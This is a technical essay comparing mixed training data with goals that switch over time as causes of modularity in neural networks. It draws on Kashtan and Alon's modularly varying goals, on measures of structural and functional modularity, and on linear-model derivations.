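# Mixed training data versus goals that switch over time as causes of modularity in neural networks

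## The two training regimes and what counts as a module

A neural network is modular when it divides into parts that do separate jobs and depend little on one another. Biology has many such parts: animals have a separate heart and liver, and protein subunits keep their function when biologists fuse them to other proteins. Artificial neural networks consist of simple units joined by adjustable connections called weights. In the simplest kind, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Artificial networks have no modules before training, so any that appear are a result of training.

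One well-known proposal is that changing demands produce modules. If the demands on an organism keep changing, one piece at a time, a design with separable pieces can adapt when a tangled one can't. Simulations published in 2005 seemed to support this. Language models appear to train under the opposite condition, with a single loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) from start to finish and a thoroughly shuffled corpus. But each small batch contains a different mix of program code, fiction and encyclopedia articles. This variety might promote modularity as change seemed to in the simulations, though it isn't obvious that it does.

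### Evolution under changing goals

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one on a task, lets the best scorers reproduce with random mutations, and repeats. The resulting designs usually work but are usually not modular. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon looked for what real evolution had that these simulations lacked, and proposed that it was a goal that changes over time.

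Kashtan and Alon first evolved logic circuits made of NAND gates. A circuit took four binary inputs and had to compute (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z), where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ. When this goal stayed fixed, the evolved circuits were highly non-modular. They then switched the middle AND to an OR, or back, every 20 generations. Of the 16 possible inputs, the AND goal gives 1 on four and the OR goal on twelve, so a circuit that is perfect for one goal gets only eight of 16 right just after a switch, which is no better than chance. But both goals use the same two XORs and differ only in the last step. If a circuit has one part for x and y, another for w and z, and a small part that combines their outputs, only the combining part has to change.

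*Evolution of Modularity*, a post summarising a chapter of Alon's textbook on systems biology, reports that circuits evolved under switching goals had a modular structure that mirrored the structure of the goals. They also reached a given level of performance much faster than circuits evolved under the fixed goal, even though their target changed every 20 generations.

The other experiment used small neural networks that read a "retina" four pixels wide and two high. Certain patterns in the left half counted as a left object (L), and certain patterns in the right half counted as a right object (R). The network had to compute "L AND R". Under that fixed goal, the networks were again non-modular. When the goal alternated between "L AND R" and "L OR R", Kashtan and Alon reported networks with one module for each side of the retina and a small final part that combined the two signals. Langdon,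 who keeps a bibliography of genetic programming, lists a population of 600, with separate "islands" that exchanged copies of their 50 best networks every ten generations.

In this recipe, called modularly varying goals (MVG), the goals change over time but all share the same sub-tasks. The shared sub-tasks are essential because evolution has nothing to carry over between completely random goals. Langdon's entry also includes a tentative explanation of why the recipe works. Over many changes, the population seems to drift towards a region of design space where good solutions for each goal lie close together, and the modular networks seem to be in that region. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) later gave the idea a mathematical form in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*.

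The evidence that MVG explains modularity in real biology is mostly qualitative. Different bacteria must chase or avoid different chemicals, and they have separate components for sensing, processing and motion. By contrast, the demands on a ribosome hardly vary, and most of its pieces have no obvious individual function. *Evolution of Modularity* gives both examples and acknowledges that quantitative evidence is lacking. The famous retina result is also less secure than it may seem, because a 2022 attempt to replicate it mostly failed.

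### Training on a shuffled corpus

Modern networks learn by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the direction and steepness with which the loss rises as that weight grows, and the training program moves each weight a little the other way. To compute the gradient over a whole corpus at every step would take far too long, so the program draws a small random sample, a minibatch of B examples, and uses the average gradient over the sample:

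$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla \ell(\theta, x_i)$$

Here θ is all the weights, η is the step size and ℓ(θ, xᵢ) is the loss on example xᵢ. The method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) because the sample is random.

Suppose a corpus is half code, three tenths fiction and two tenths encyclopedia text. If the examples are independent and identically distributed, every draw has the same 50, 30 and 20 per cent chances, whatever came before it. A batch of ten might hold six pieces of code, three of fiction and one encyclopedia article, and the next batch four, three and three. The loss that all these batches estimate stays put:

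$$L(\theta) = 0.5\,L_{\text{code}}(\theta) + 0.3\,L_{\text{fiction}}(\theta) + 0.2\,L_{\text{encyclopedia}}(\theta)$$

Averaged over all the batches that could have come up, the batch gradient equals the gradient of L. There is no step at which fiction stops counting and code begins to. (Real training runs usually shuffle the corpus once and work through it, which is not quite independent drawing, though for a large corpus it comes close.)

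Unlike the retina's input, text also contains a context cue, meaning anything in the input that the network can use to identify the task. For example, a line of Python is recognizable as Python. The retina's eight pixels don't show whether the current goal uses AND or OR.

These two regimes are the ends of a family of schedules, and the experiments in the literature fall at various places within it.

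| Schedule | What the network trains on | Does the loss change over time? | Do earlier tasks return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed task | Task A throughout | No | There is only one |
| One-pass blocked training | All of task A, then all of task B | Once | No |
| Switching training | A block of A, a block of B, A again, and so on | At every block boundary | Yes, repeatedly |
| Mixed training | Examples drawn at random from A and B | No | They never leave |

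In switching training, the block length, or how long each goal lasts before the next replaces it, matters. Modularly varying goals (MVG) is switching training in which the goals share sub-tasks. A schedule that alternates between two unrelated tasks is therefore switching training but not MVG.

The papers use the word "interleaved" in different ways. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (2022) uses it for a condition close to mixed training, in which a network under ordinary SGD meets both tasks intermixed. In the contrasting blocked condition, learning the second task made the network forget the first. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022) applies the word to human volunteers whose task switched from trial to trial. In *A Neural Network Model of Continual Learning with Cognitive Control* (2022), interleaving makes learning worse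 because the model maintains a signal for the current context, and the old signal lingers and interferes after each of the many switches. Order matters a great deal in that model, but it has no effect within a minibatch, where the program averages the gradients of all the examples before it changes any weight.

The word "blocked" can also mislead, because it covers two different schedules. In one-pass blocked training, the volunteers practised each task for hundreds of trials in a row and switched tasks only once before the test. Kashtan and Alon's populations also evolved in blocks, under one goal at a time, but the old goal always came back. A result about one schedule doesn't apply to the other without further argument.

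### What counts as a module

"Modularity" can refer to two different properties. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, divide definitions of modularity into those based on weights and those based on activity. Structural modularity means that connections are dense within groups of units and sparse between groups. Functional specialisation means that different units or subnetworks serve different tasks, which researchers can detect by measuring their activity or by removing them.

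The usual measure of structure is the Q score. A count of the links between groups won't do, because some division with few links between its groups nearly always exists. *Modularity and community structure in networks* therefore compares the links inside groups with the number to expect if chance had placed the links. In the notation of *Overlapping modularity at the critical point of k-clique percolation* (2013),

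$$Q = \sum_{\alpha}\left[\frac{l_\alpha}{M} - \left(\frac{d_\alpha}{2M}\right)^2\right]$$

where M is the number of links in the network, l_α the number inside group α, and d_α the sum of the degrees of the group's members (a node's degree is the number of links it has). The network's score is Q for the best grouping that a search can find.

A six-node network shows how the modularity score Q works. It has inputs a and b, hidden units h₁ and h₂, and outputs A and B, where A should reproduce a and B should reproduce b. Suppose the only links run from a to h₁ to A and from b to h₂ to B, and each chain is treated as a group. Each group contains two of the four links and its degrees add up to 4, so Q = 2 × [2/4 − (4/8)²] = 0.5. Adding a link from a to h₂ brings the total to five links and each group's degrees to 5, so Q falls to 2 × [2/5 − (5/10)²] = 0.3. If both inputs connect to both hidden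 units and both hidden units connect to both outputs, the same grouping gives Q = 2 × [2/8 − (8/16)²] = 0, and no other grouping gives a higher value.

*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) points out that Q cannot exceed 1 − 1/g for g groups of equal size, which gives a maximum of 0.5 for two groups. A score of 0.35 is therefore high for a network with two modules but modest for one with ten. Random networks also score above zero, because a search for the best grouping will find some groups by chance. Kashtan and Alon dealt with both problems by rescaling Q so that 0 means "as modular as a random network" and 1 means "as modular as possible". Their scores are therefore not comparable with raw values of Q.

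A harder problem is deciding how to turn a trained network's weights, which vary in size, into links. Two strong connections whose effects cancel will also count as strong links, even though together they have no effect. Lange and colleagues instead calculated Q from the similarity between units. They tried similarity in how units respond to inputs and similarity in how units affect the output, and the two kinds of measure produced largely different groupings of units. A value of Q in a paper may therefore describe wiring or activity, and it's worth checking which.

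The strictest test of functional modularity is the double dissociation, which comes from neurology. Damage to one region impairs one ability and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. Experimenters can damage artificial networks at will. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained one network jointly on five arithmetic rules, then silenced each weight in turn to see which rules the network then performed worse on. Next, they kept only the quarter of the weights that mattered most for a given rule and tested what the reduced network could still do.

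### One without the other

It would be convenient if structure and function went together. Béna and Goodman built a case where they come apart. Two subnetworks of 100 units each, densely connected inside, each received the image of a handwritten digit. The joint task was to output one of the two digits or the other, depending on whether their parities (odd or even) matched. Each side could have specialised in its own digit, since a single bit, the parity, was all that had to cross. The experimenters set the fraction p of possible cross-connections that existed, which fixes the structural score at

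$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

and then measured specialisation in three ways: by retraining a narrow readout on each subnetwork, by searching for the weights that each digit needed, and by correlating activity while one digit stayed the same.

At Q = 0.35 there was little or no specialisation on any of the three measures. On two of them, it began to rise only above Q = 0.49, where fewer than one in a hundred possible cross-connections remained. This is less surprising given that Q = 0.35 corresponds to p of about 0.18, which still leaves about 1,800 connections in each direction to carry one bit. Nothing in such wiring prevents a subnetwork from processing its neighbour's digit.

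The finding held up in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) with modules of 25 units and a measure based on removing a module. Specialisation was still only weak above Q = 0.4. It also depended on factors that Q doesn't measure, such as the number of units in each module and how well one digit predicted the other. The experimenters imposed the structure of these toy networks by hand, and structure that training produces by itself may well track function better. Still, a high Q at the end of a run is not by itself evidence that the groups do different jobs.

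The six-node network can also show the opposite case. In a fully connected version, the hidden units are h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b, and the outputs are A = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and B = (h₁ − h₂)/2. The outputs are exactly right, every connection is in use, and Q is 0. Deleting either hidden unit makes both outputs wrong. But subtracting the average of the two hidden units from each one sets A to zero and leaves B intact, while replacing each with that average sets B to zero and leaves A intact. This is a clean double dissociation in a network with no structural modules or specialised units. It is possible because the two functions occupy separate directions in activity space that don't line up with the units.

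Something like this happens in trained networks too. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) studied recurrent networks (networks that feed their own activity back in at each time step) trained on 11 tasks from cognitive psychology. They examined two tasks that share no computation, responding opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. In networks whose units used the smooth, saturating tanh function, removing the units that seemed to belong to one task gave a dissociation score of 0.00. The score was 0.37 after the best rotation of the activity space and 0.47 after the best invertible linear map. In networks that used the softplus function instead, removing individual units gave a score of 0.59 without any such transformation.

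A search over all linear maps has far more freedom to find a separation than a search over units, which could make the comparison unfair. Saha and colleagues tested the removals on held-out data, which addresses much of this concern. Extra freedom also doesn't automatically raise the score, since in the softplus networks the freer linear map did slightly worse than the rotation (0.70 against 0.73).

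The two properties can also appear at different times. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) trained recurrent networks under a constraint that pushed groups of units to share less information. Modularity in the correlations between units rose early and modularity in the wiring followed slowly, so whether a network counts as modular halfway through training depends on the measure.

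### The question, and what "selection pressure" can mean

The question about mixed training took its present form in a 2022 project on selection theorems, which are results about what kinds of internal structure evolution or training will favour across a broad class of environments. The project defined a change of goal as modular if two networks exist, one good at the old goal and one good at the new, whose weights differ only inside a single submodule. If the submodule holds a tenth of the weights, such a network has only a tenth as many dimensions to search after the change, so it should re-adapt (regain good performance) sooner.

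One reader of the proposal noticed that the definition is too broad. A large network often needs only a tenth of its weights for the whole task. Any two goals would then pass the test, because the network could switch between them by changing only that tenth, which would count as a submodule even though the other weights are idle. The project's researchers accepted this objection.

The project also gave another reason to doubt its own argument. A network that sees the same switch between AND and OR hundreds of times might develop a tangled structure that is specialised for that switch and adapts to it faster than any modular design. To prevent this, the project proposed drawing goals at random from a large pool with common sub-tasks and never repeating one. Ordinary training similarly uses a fresh random sample for each batch, so the project asked whether SGD itself introduces an effective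 variation in the goal, similar to MVG or its randomised version.

It is doubtful that large modern networks are modular without anyone having tried to make them so, though the question was meant to explain why they seemed to be, at least somewhat. Repeating the measurements with a different metric showed no modularity beyond chance, and *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) starts from the observation that SGD on large networks tends not to find modular solutions even when the task is modular. If mixed training does favor modularity, the effect can't be overwhelming.

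"Pressure" needs some care here, because a network in training has no population and no offspring. Part of the gap between evolution and gradient descent closes on inspection. Take a single network with weights x and loss U(x). Nudge every weight by an independent Gaussian amount with variance σ². If the loss changes by ΔU, keep the nudge with probability min(1, e^(−βΔU)), where β sets how strict the rule is, and otherwise restore the old weights. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that for small nudges the weights then follow

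$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla U(x) + \text{noise}$$

which is gradient descent with learning rate βσ²/2 and some Gaussian noise on top. Blind mutation with a filter goes, on average, where calculated descent goes, and one copy of the network is enough.

The theorem doesn't cover Kashtan and Alon's simulations. Whitelam and colleagues say that schemes with interacting populations or mutating wiring do not reduce to simple gradient descent, and a logic circuit has no small mutations because a wire either runs to a gate or it doesn't. Circuits in a population also compete with each other, which a single network doesn't do. Two circuits with equal scores before a goal switch can leave very different numbers of descendants after it if one recovers faster. This is literally selection for re-adaptation, and gradient descent has no counterpart to it.

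For a gradient-trained network, selection pressure can only mean a bias in where training ends up. Many weight settings reach the same low loss, and some are modular, though most probably are not. The training schedule can make some of these settings easier to reach or harder to leave. For example, when the goal switches from AND to OR, a network whose weights are far from any setting that suits OR has a large loss, and the updates move its weights a long way. If solutions to both goals are close together, the weights move only a little and return when the goal switches back. The claim that switching favours modules means that, over many random starting points and at equal loss, switching runs end in modular settings more often than runs on one fixed goal do. The claim about shuffled text is the same except that it concerns mixed training, which has no goal switches to create the bias.

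## When fast switching becomes an average over goals

In the simplest mathematical model of MVG, mixed training produces modules without goal switches. Shortening the blocks of training on each goal turns switching training into mixed training, and the result is at least as modular as before.

### One goal and its non-modular optimum

Kashtan and colleagues replaced the circuits and networks of 2005 with a single N × N matrix A, which turns an input vector v into an output vector Av. A goal is a list of k input vectors, each paired with the output it should produce. If the inputs are the columns of a matrix V and the desired outputs are the columns of U, the fitness of A is

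$$F(A) = F_0 - \|AV-U\|^2 - \varepsilon\|A\|^2$$

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries and F₀ is the highest possible benefit. The middle term is the error. The last term is a cost for having large entries, which stands for the burden on a cell of building and maintaining its circuits. The number ε sets the weight of this cost and is small, because a correct output matters more than a cheap circuit. In machine-learning terms, this is linear regression with an L2 penalty (a charge on the squared size of the weights).

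A modular matrix is block-diagonal. Its non-zero entries are all in square blocks along the diagonal, so each group of outputs depends only on its own group of inputs. A goal is modular if some block-diagonal matrix achieves it.

The model uses hill-climbing instead of a population. Every entry of A changes at a speed proportional to the slope of the fitness, dA/dt = r∇F, where r is the rate of evolution. This is gradient descent on −F, so the differences between evolution and gradient descent don't matter here. Kashtan and colleagues obtained similar results with genetic algorithms.

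Now take N = 2. Goal 1 maps the input (1, 1) to the output (1, 1). The first row of A must then satisfy a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1 and the second row a₂₁ + a₂₂ = 1. The identity matrix meets both conditions, and so does every other matrix whose rows add up to 1. The penalty decides between them. At the maximum of F the slopes are zero, which for the first row means

$$\varepsilon a_{11} + (a_{11}+a_{12}-1) = 0, \qquad \varepsilon a_{12} + (a_{11}+a_{12}-1) = 0$$

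Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the two entries are equal, and both come to 1/(2 + ε). The second row works out the same way. For small ε the best matrix is therefore

$$A^* = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is as non-modular as a 2 × 2 matrix can be. Its squared entries add up to 1, for a cost of ε, while the identity matrix costs 2ε. The two inputs are always equal under goal 1, so either of them, or any weighted average, gives the right output. Splitting a weight of 1 into two halves cuts the sum of squares by half.

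This preference for spreading comes from the square in the penalty. Kashtan and colleagues report similar conclusions for a penalty on absolute values. But under goal 1, that penalty is the same for the rows (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2), so it neither favors nor disfavors the modular matrix.

### Two goals and the average between them

Goal 2 maps (1, −1) to (1, −1), which requires a₁₁ − a₁₂ = 1 and a₂₁ − a₂₂ = −1. The best matrix for this goal alone has 1/2 on the diagonal and −1/2 off it, so it is also non-modular. But only the identity matrix satisfies both goals. In the plane of a₁₁ and a₁₂, the solutions to each goal form a line, and the two lines cross at (1, 0). The corresponding lines for the second row cross at (0, 1).

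When the goals alternate, the first row moves towards one line, then towards the other, and ends up close to where they cross. Neither goal alone is enough to determine the identity matrix. Kashtan and colleagues describe the matrix as a kind of memory that carries information about the previous goal into the current block.

The link to mixed training appears when the blocks become very short. Suppose one full cycle lasts a time τ, with a share p for goal 1 and 1 − p for goal 2. Over the cycle,

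$$A(t+\tau) = A(t) + r\tau\left[p\,\nabla F_1(A) + (1-p)\,\nabla F_2(A)\right] + O(\tau^2)$$

The error term arises because A has already moved a little when the second block begins. The movement is of order τ, so it changes the slope by an amount of order τ, and that slope acts for a time of order τ. There are 1/τ cycles in each unit of time, so the accumulated error is of order τ and vanishes as the blocks shrink. What remains is

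$$\frac{dA}{dt} = r\,\nabla\left[p\,F_1(A) + (1-p)\,F_2(A)\right]$$

which is hill-climbing on the average fitness. Mixed training that draws goal 1 with probability p and goal 2 with probability 1 − p has exactly this average gradient.

This step holds whenever the fitness function is smooth and the blocks are so short that the weights hardly move within one, even if A is not a matrix. Very fast switching and mixed training are therefore closely related in deep networks too. The single peak of the averaged landscape, however, is specific to the linear model.

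### Why the mixture weights barely matter

The position of that peak is easiest to find with the sum s = a₁₁ + a₁₂ and the difference d = a₁₁ − a₁₂, because goal 1 constrains only s and goal 2 only d. Setting the slopes of the average fitness to zero gives

$$s = \frac{2p}{2p+\varepsilon}, \qquad d = \frac{2(1-p)}{2(1-p)+\varepsilon}$$

With equal shares, both are 1/(1 + ε), so the first row is (1/(1 + ε), 0) and the whole matrix is the identity, shrunk very slightly by the penalty.

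With unequal shares, p appears above and below the line and nearly cancels. Let ε = 0.01. If goal 1 takes 90 per cent of the time, the diagonal entries are 0.973 and the off-diagonal ones 0.021. At 99 per cent they are 0.831 and 0.164, and only at 99.9 per cent (0.581 and 0.414) does the matrix come close to the non-modular optimum for goal 1. The mixture matters once the share of the rarer goal is down to about ε. (Kashtan and colleagues print this threshold as 1/ε, which must be a slip, since no share of time can exceed 1.)

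The cancellation happens because a single matrix achieves both goals, so giving more weight to one doesn't mean sacrificing the other. Something similar happens in deep networks that can fit all of their training data. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs and weighted the loss on one class up to 256 times as heavily as the loss on the other. The weights strongly affected the classifiers early in training, but after enough passes through the data the effect disappeared for most of the ratios. An L2 penalty brought part of it back. The 2 × 2 matrix is similar in that the shares would have no effect on where it ends up if ε were 0.

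They would still affect how fast it gets there. The difference d approaches its final value at a rate proportional to 4(1 − p) + 2ε, so the network learns a rare goal slowly. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) describes the same pattern in its review of the field. It cites work in which loss weights left the final model unchanged but could speed up convergence on imbalanced data, and other work in which larger models responded less to the weights than smaller ones.

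The analogy with pretraining is limited because a language model can't fit its corpus exactly. When a model has to make errors, as when a straight line is fitted to points on a curve, the weight given to each part of the data determines where those errors fall. The proportions of code and fiction can therefore change the solution, which never happens in the linear model with a shared solution.

### Why two goals converge faster than one

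The same coordinates explain the other main claim of the 2009 work, that MVG speeds up evolution. In units of time where r = 1, goal 1 by itself gives

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -4(s-1) - 2\varepsilon s, \qquad \frac{dd}{dt} = -2\varepsilon d$$

The decay rates, or eigenvalues, are 4 + 2ε for the sum and 2ε for the difference. With ε = 0.01, the sum settles in a time of about 0.25 and the difference in about 50. The slower rate sets the convergence time, which is of order 1/ε. The first row moves quickly to the line of solutions, then slowly along it towards (1/2, 1/2).

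When the two goals get equal time, each supplies the slope that the other lacks. Both rates become 2 + 2ε, so the whole matrix settles in a time of order 1. The result holds in any number of dimensions. A single goal with k independent pairs leaves N − k eigenvalues at 2ε for each row of A, but pooling enough goals to cover all N input directions removes every small eigenvalue.

The ratio of the two convergence times is of order 1/ε, so the speedup is largest when convergence under a fixed goal is slowest. Simulations of logic circuits showed a similar pattern, with the speedup growing as roughly the 0.7 power of the time needed under a fixed goal.

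The linear model's speedup differs somewhat from the one in the circuits, where researchers counted the generations until the first perfect solution. In the linear model, every point on the line gives the right output for goal 1, and the matrix reaches that line almost at once. The penalty then takes a time of order 1/ε to shrink the weights. So the model explains how switching removes a flat direction, but it doesn't show that switching helps a network learn a task sooner. Kashtan and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks the many plateaus and local peaks of the circuit landscapes. Mixed training follows the same averaged equation, so it converges just as fast.

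### What makes the answer modular

The general solution separates two conditions that the 2 × 2 example runs together. Collect the inputs of all the goals in one wide matrix V̄ and their outputs in Ū. As ε goes to zero, the matrix with the highest average fitness is

$$A = \bar{U}\bar{V}^{+}$$

where V̄⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, the standard substitute for an inverse when a matrix isn't square. If one modular matrix M achieves every goal, then Ū = MV̄ and A = MV̄V̄⁺. The product V̄V̄⁺ is a projection onto the space that the inputs span. When the pooled inputs span all N dimensions, this projection is the identity and A = M.

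A single goal has fewer than N input vectors, so its projection keeps only part of the space and usually mixes the blocks. For goal 1, the projection is the matrix of halves, and multiplying the identity by this matrix gives the non-modular optimum found above.

In a three-dimensional example, Kashtan and colleagues used two goals with two input-output pairs each. One modular matrix achieved both goals. It copied the first input to the first output and produced the other two outputs from the sum and difference of the other two inputs. Its squared entries add up to 5. Under the first goal alone, a non-modular matrix also worked, with a smaller sum of about 3.7. With both goals, the four pairs were more than enough to determine a 3 × 3 matrix, and only the modular matrix satisfied them all.

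So the pooled data must determine A uniquely, and that matrix must be modular. The second condition can easily fail. Suppose goal 1 stays the same, but goal 2 maps (1, −1) to (0, 0) instead of (1, −1). Each goal is still modular on its own by the definition above, since the zero matrix achieves the new goal 2. The conditions on the first row are now a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1 and a₁₁ − a₁₂ = 0, and these lines cross at (1/2, 1/2). Alternating between the goals, or mixing them, leads quickly and reliably to the matrix whose entries are all 1/2. Kashtan and colleagues mention such cases, in which the solution sets cross away from the axes and varying the goals speeds up convergence to a non-modular matrix.

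The first condition is sufficient but not necessary. In six dimensions, two goals with two pairs each supply only four input directions, which leaves A undetermined. Kashtan and colleagues still obtained a block-modular matrix. The penalty determines which of the remaining solutions is reached, and that solution is modular if the space spanned by the inputs divides along the blocks. They also proved that the blocks in A match the blocks in the correlations between inputs and outputs over all the goals together. Shuffling the pooled data doesn't change those correlations.

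This makes it hard to accept Kashtan and colleagues' interpretation that the modular structure is sub-optimal and is selected for its ability to adapt to the different goals. The structure is sub-optimal for goal 1 alone, but it maximises average fitness, and once it has formed, switching between goals that share it requires no adaptation. Unlike the logic circuits of 2005, the identity matrix doesn't have to rewire at every switch. In this case, the model amounts to regression recovering a modular matrix from enough data.

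If the goal stops changing, modularity also decays, over a time of order 1/ε. In the linear model, this happens because training no longer includes data for the other goal, which were all that held d at 1, and not because the matrix needs continual change. Mixed training always includes data for both goals.

### Longer blocks

Longer blocks give the matrix more time to move towards the current goal's optimum. The hill-climbing equations give the following first row of the matrix for the two goals in the worked example, with equal blocks and ε = 0.01. The values are those at the end of each goal 1 block, once the cycle has settled.

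| Block length (in units of 1/r) | a₁₁ | a₁₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0, equivalent to mixed training | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.985 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.090 |
| 100 | 0.565 | 0.430 |
| Goal 1 throughout | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The matrix stays nearly modular as long as the blocks are much shorter than 1/ε. Kashtan and colleagues found a speedup over this same wide range of switching times. But longer blocks never make the matrix more modular, and mixed training has the most modular entry in the table. This is consistent with an earlier simulation in *On the Origin of Modular Variation* (Lipson, Pollack and Suh, 2002), in which modular separation grew with the logarithm of the rate of variation.

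Without the penalty, training works even with very long blocks. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) studied linear models trained to convergence on each task in turn. Gradient descent stops at the solution nearest to its starting point, so each block projects the weights onto the current task's set of solutions. Starting from zero, the first row of the 2 × 2 matrix goes to (1/2, 1/2) under goal 1, then to (1, 0) under goal 2. One block on each goal is therefore enough to find the modular matrix.

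That happens because the two inputs are at right angles. If goal 2 instead maps (1, 0) to (1, 0), the lines meet at 45 degrees and the row moves through (1/2, 1/2), (1, 1/2), (3/4, 1/4), (1, 1/4) and so on. The unwanted entry a₁₂ halves with each cycle but never reaches zero, so each return to an earlier task now brings the row closer to satisfying both goals. The smaller the angle between the solution sets, the slower the approach. Bauschke and Borwein proved this relation for two such sets, and Censor and Zaknoon (2018) include it in their review, *Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems*.

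Weights far from the shared solution can therefore still give a low error on every task. For T tasks in a repeating cycle, Evron and colleagues (2022) showed that the average error after k blocks is at most about T²/√k, whatever the tasks are. They give no such limit for the distance to the shared solution, which can shrink arbitrarily slowly. If the shared solution is the modular one, good performance on all the goals doesn't prove that training has reached it.

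Slow switching can also resemble mixed training if the tasks come in random order. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, proved that training a linear model to convergence on one task is equivalent to a single SGD step of size 1 on a modified loss. The modified loss for each task is half the squared distance from the weights to that task's nearest solution. Training in long blocks in random order is therefore SGD on this loss with one whole task per step. The modified loss weights errors differently from the original, but if the tasks share a solution, both losses are zero there. Random order can also partly replace returning to old tasks. With T tasks in random order and no repeats, the guaranteed upper limit on forgetting still falls in proportion to 1/T^(1/4).

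### Goals that nearly agree and goals that conflict

All of this depends on the goals sharing a solution. Kashtan and colleagues also tried goals whose modules were nearly identical. Under one goal, the first output had to equal the first input, and under the other, it had to equal 1 + η times the first input, with η = 0.1. The matrix quickly became modular and then moved back and forth between two similar modular solutions.

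A single weight a is enough to show what block length does here. Let its correct value be 1 under goal 1 and 1 + η under goal 2, and ignore the penalty. Mixed training with equal shares holds it at 1 + η/2, which is wrong by η/2 for both goals however long training lasts. Under switching with block length E (again with r = 1), the error left at the end of each block is

$$\frac{\eta}{1+e^{2E}}$$

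For very short blocks this is also η/2, as the averaging argument requires. It falls to 0.12η at E = 1 and 0.02η at E = 2. Kashtan and colleagues estimate that tracking each goal requires blocks longer than roughly η/r, the distance between the solutions divided by the rate of evolution. That is a reasonable order of magnitude for slow, steady movement. But in the hill-climbing equations, the weight moves faster when it has further to go, so the time needed to close a given fraction of the gap doesn't depend on η.

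Here switching training lets the weights re-adapt to each goal in turn, which mixed training can't do. Both regimes leave the matrix modular to within an error of about η, so longer blocks improve accuracy on the current goal but aren't needed for modularity.

Randomly chosen goals are usually incompatible. In one three-dimensional example from the 2009 paper, two of the three outputs could be correct for both goals, but for the first output, the three entries in its row of the matrix had to satisfy four equations. One pair of equations, one from each goal, gives a₁₁ = 0.31 and the other pair gives a₁₁ = 0.50, so no row satisfies all four. Kashtan and colleagues report that switching then leads to "confusion", in which the matrix moves around the point where the solution sets come closest and achieves neither goal.

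With short blocks the matrix sits at a compromise between the goals, but with blocks much longer than 1/r, under the hill-climbing equations, it reaches a solution for the current goal before each switch and again fails the previous one. Censor and Zaknoon recount a 1967 theorem by Gubin, Polyak and Raik, which shows that full projections onto sets with no common point settle into a repeating cycle under fairly general conditions. They also recount a 1983 result that, with small steps, the cycle shrinks towards a least-squares solution of all the equations pooled, which is the compromise that mixed training reaches. The goals in the 2005 retina task also have no common solution, since the same pixels can require a 0 under AND and a 1 under OR.

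### What a single matrix leaves out

The argument for modularity relied on the data determining A, but the data determine much less in a network with a hidden layer. In *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) studied two matrices whose product AB should equal a given matrix G. Even if G is the identity, A can be any invertible matrix, as long as B is its inverse. Almost all of these pairs are non-modular, including the one in the fully connected six-node network with hidden units a + b and a − b.

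An L2 penalty doesn't determine which pair of matrices A and B the network learns. For AB = I, the sum of the squared entries is smallest when A is a rotation or reflection, and it is the same for all of them. Once training has found a pair whose product is right for both goals, switching between the goals doesn't help either, because both error gradients are zero. Switching could still influence which pair the network reaches, but the linear model of 2009 can't be used to test this because it has only one possible end point.

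Friedlander and colleagues found that the type of mutation could determine whether the matrices became modular, without any change of goal. The matrices stayed non-modular when mutations added random numbers to the entries, but became modular when mutations multiplied the entries by random numbers, provided that the goal was modular. Their simplest illustration is the condition x + y = 1, which is the same line that goal 1 defines for each row of A. Additive mutations spread the population along the line, while multiplicative ones gathered it near (1, 0) and (0, 1), because multiplying an entry close to zero changes it little. Modular data under a fixed loss can thus produce a modular network, but only if the update rule favours sparse solutions.

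Another difference is that nonlinear landscapes can have valleys. *Tuning environmental timescales to evolve and maintain generalists* (Sachdeva, Husain and colleagues, 2019) simulated antibodies that evolved while the target alternated between two viral antigens. Generalist antibodies could bind both antigens, but valleys of low-fitness sequences separated them from specialists, which bound only one. Very fast switching was again equivalent to a fixed average landscape, and the population stayed trapped near its starting point. At intermediate switching rates, each switch pushed specialists off their fitness peaks until some became generalists, which later switches didn't disturb. In simulations based on antibody sequences from an HIV patient, alternating the antigens produced generalists, but presenting both together didn't.

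The averaging argument still holds in that study, but its practical implication is reversed. In the linear model, the average landscape leads directly to the shared solution, so mixing works as well as switching. When valleys block the way, a search on the average landscape can miss a shared solution that alternating goals would find. The generalists aren't modules, though, and a small population of discrete sequences may get stuck where a large network trained by gradient descent would not. The result is evidence about which solutions training can reach, but not much evidence about whether they are modular.

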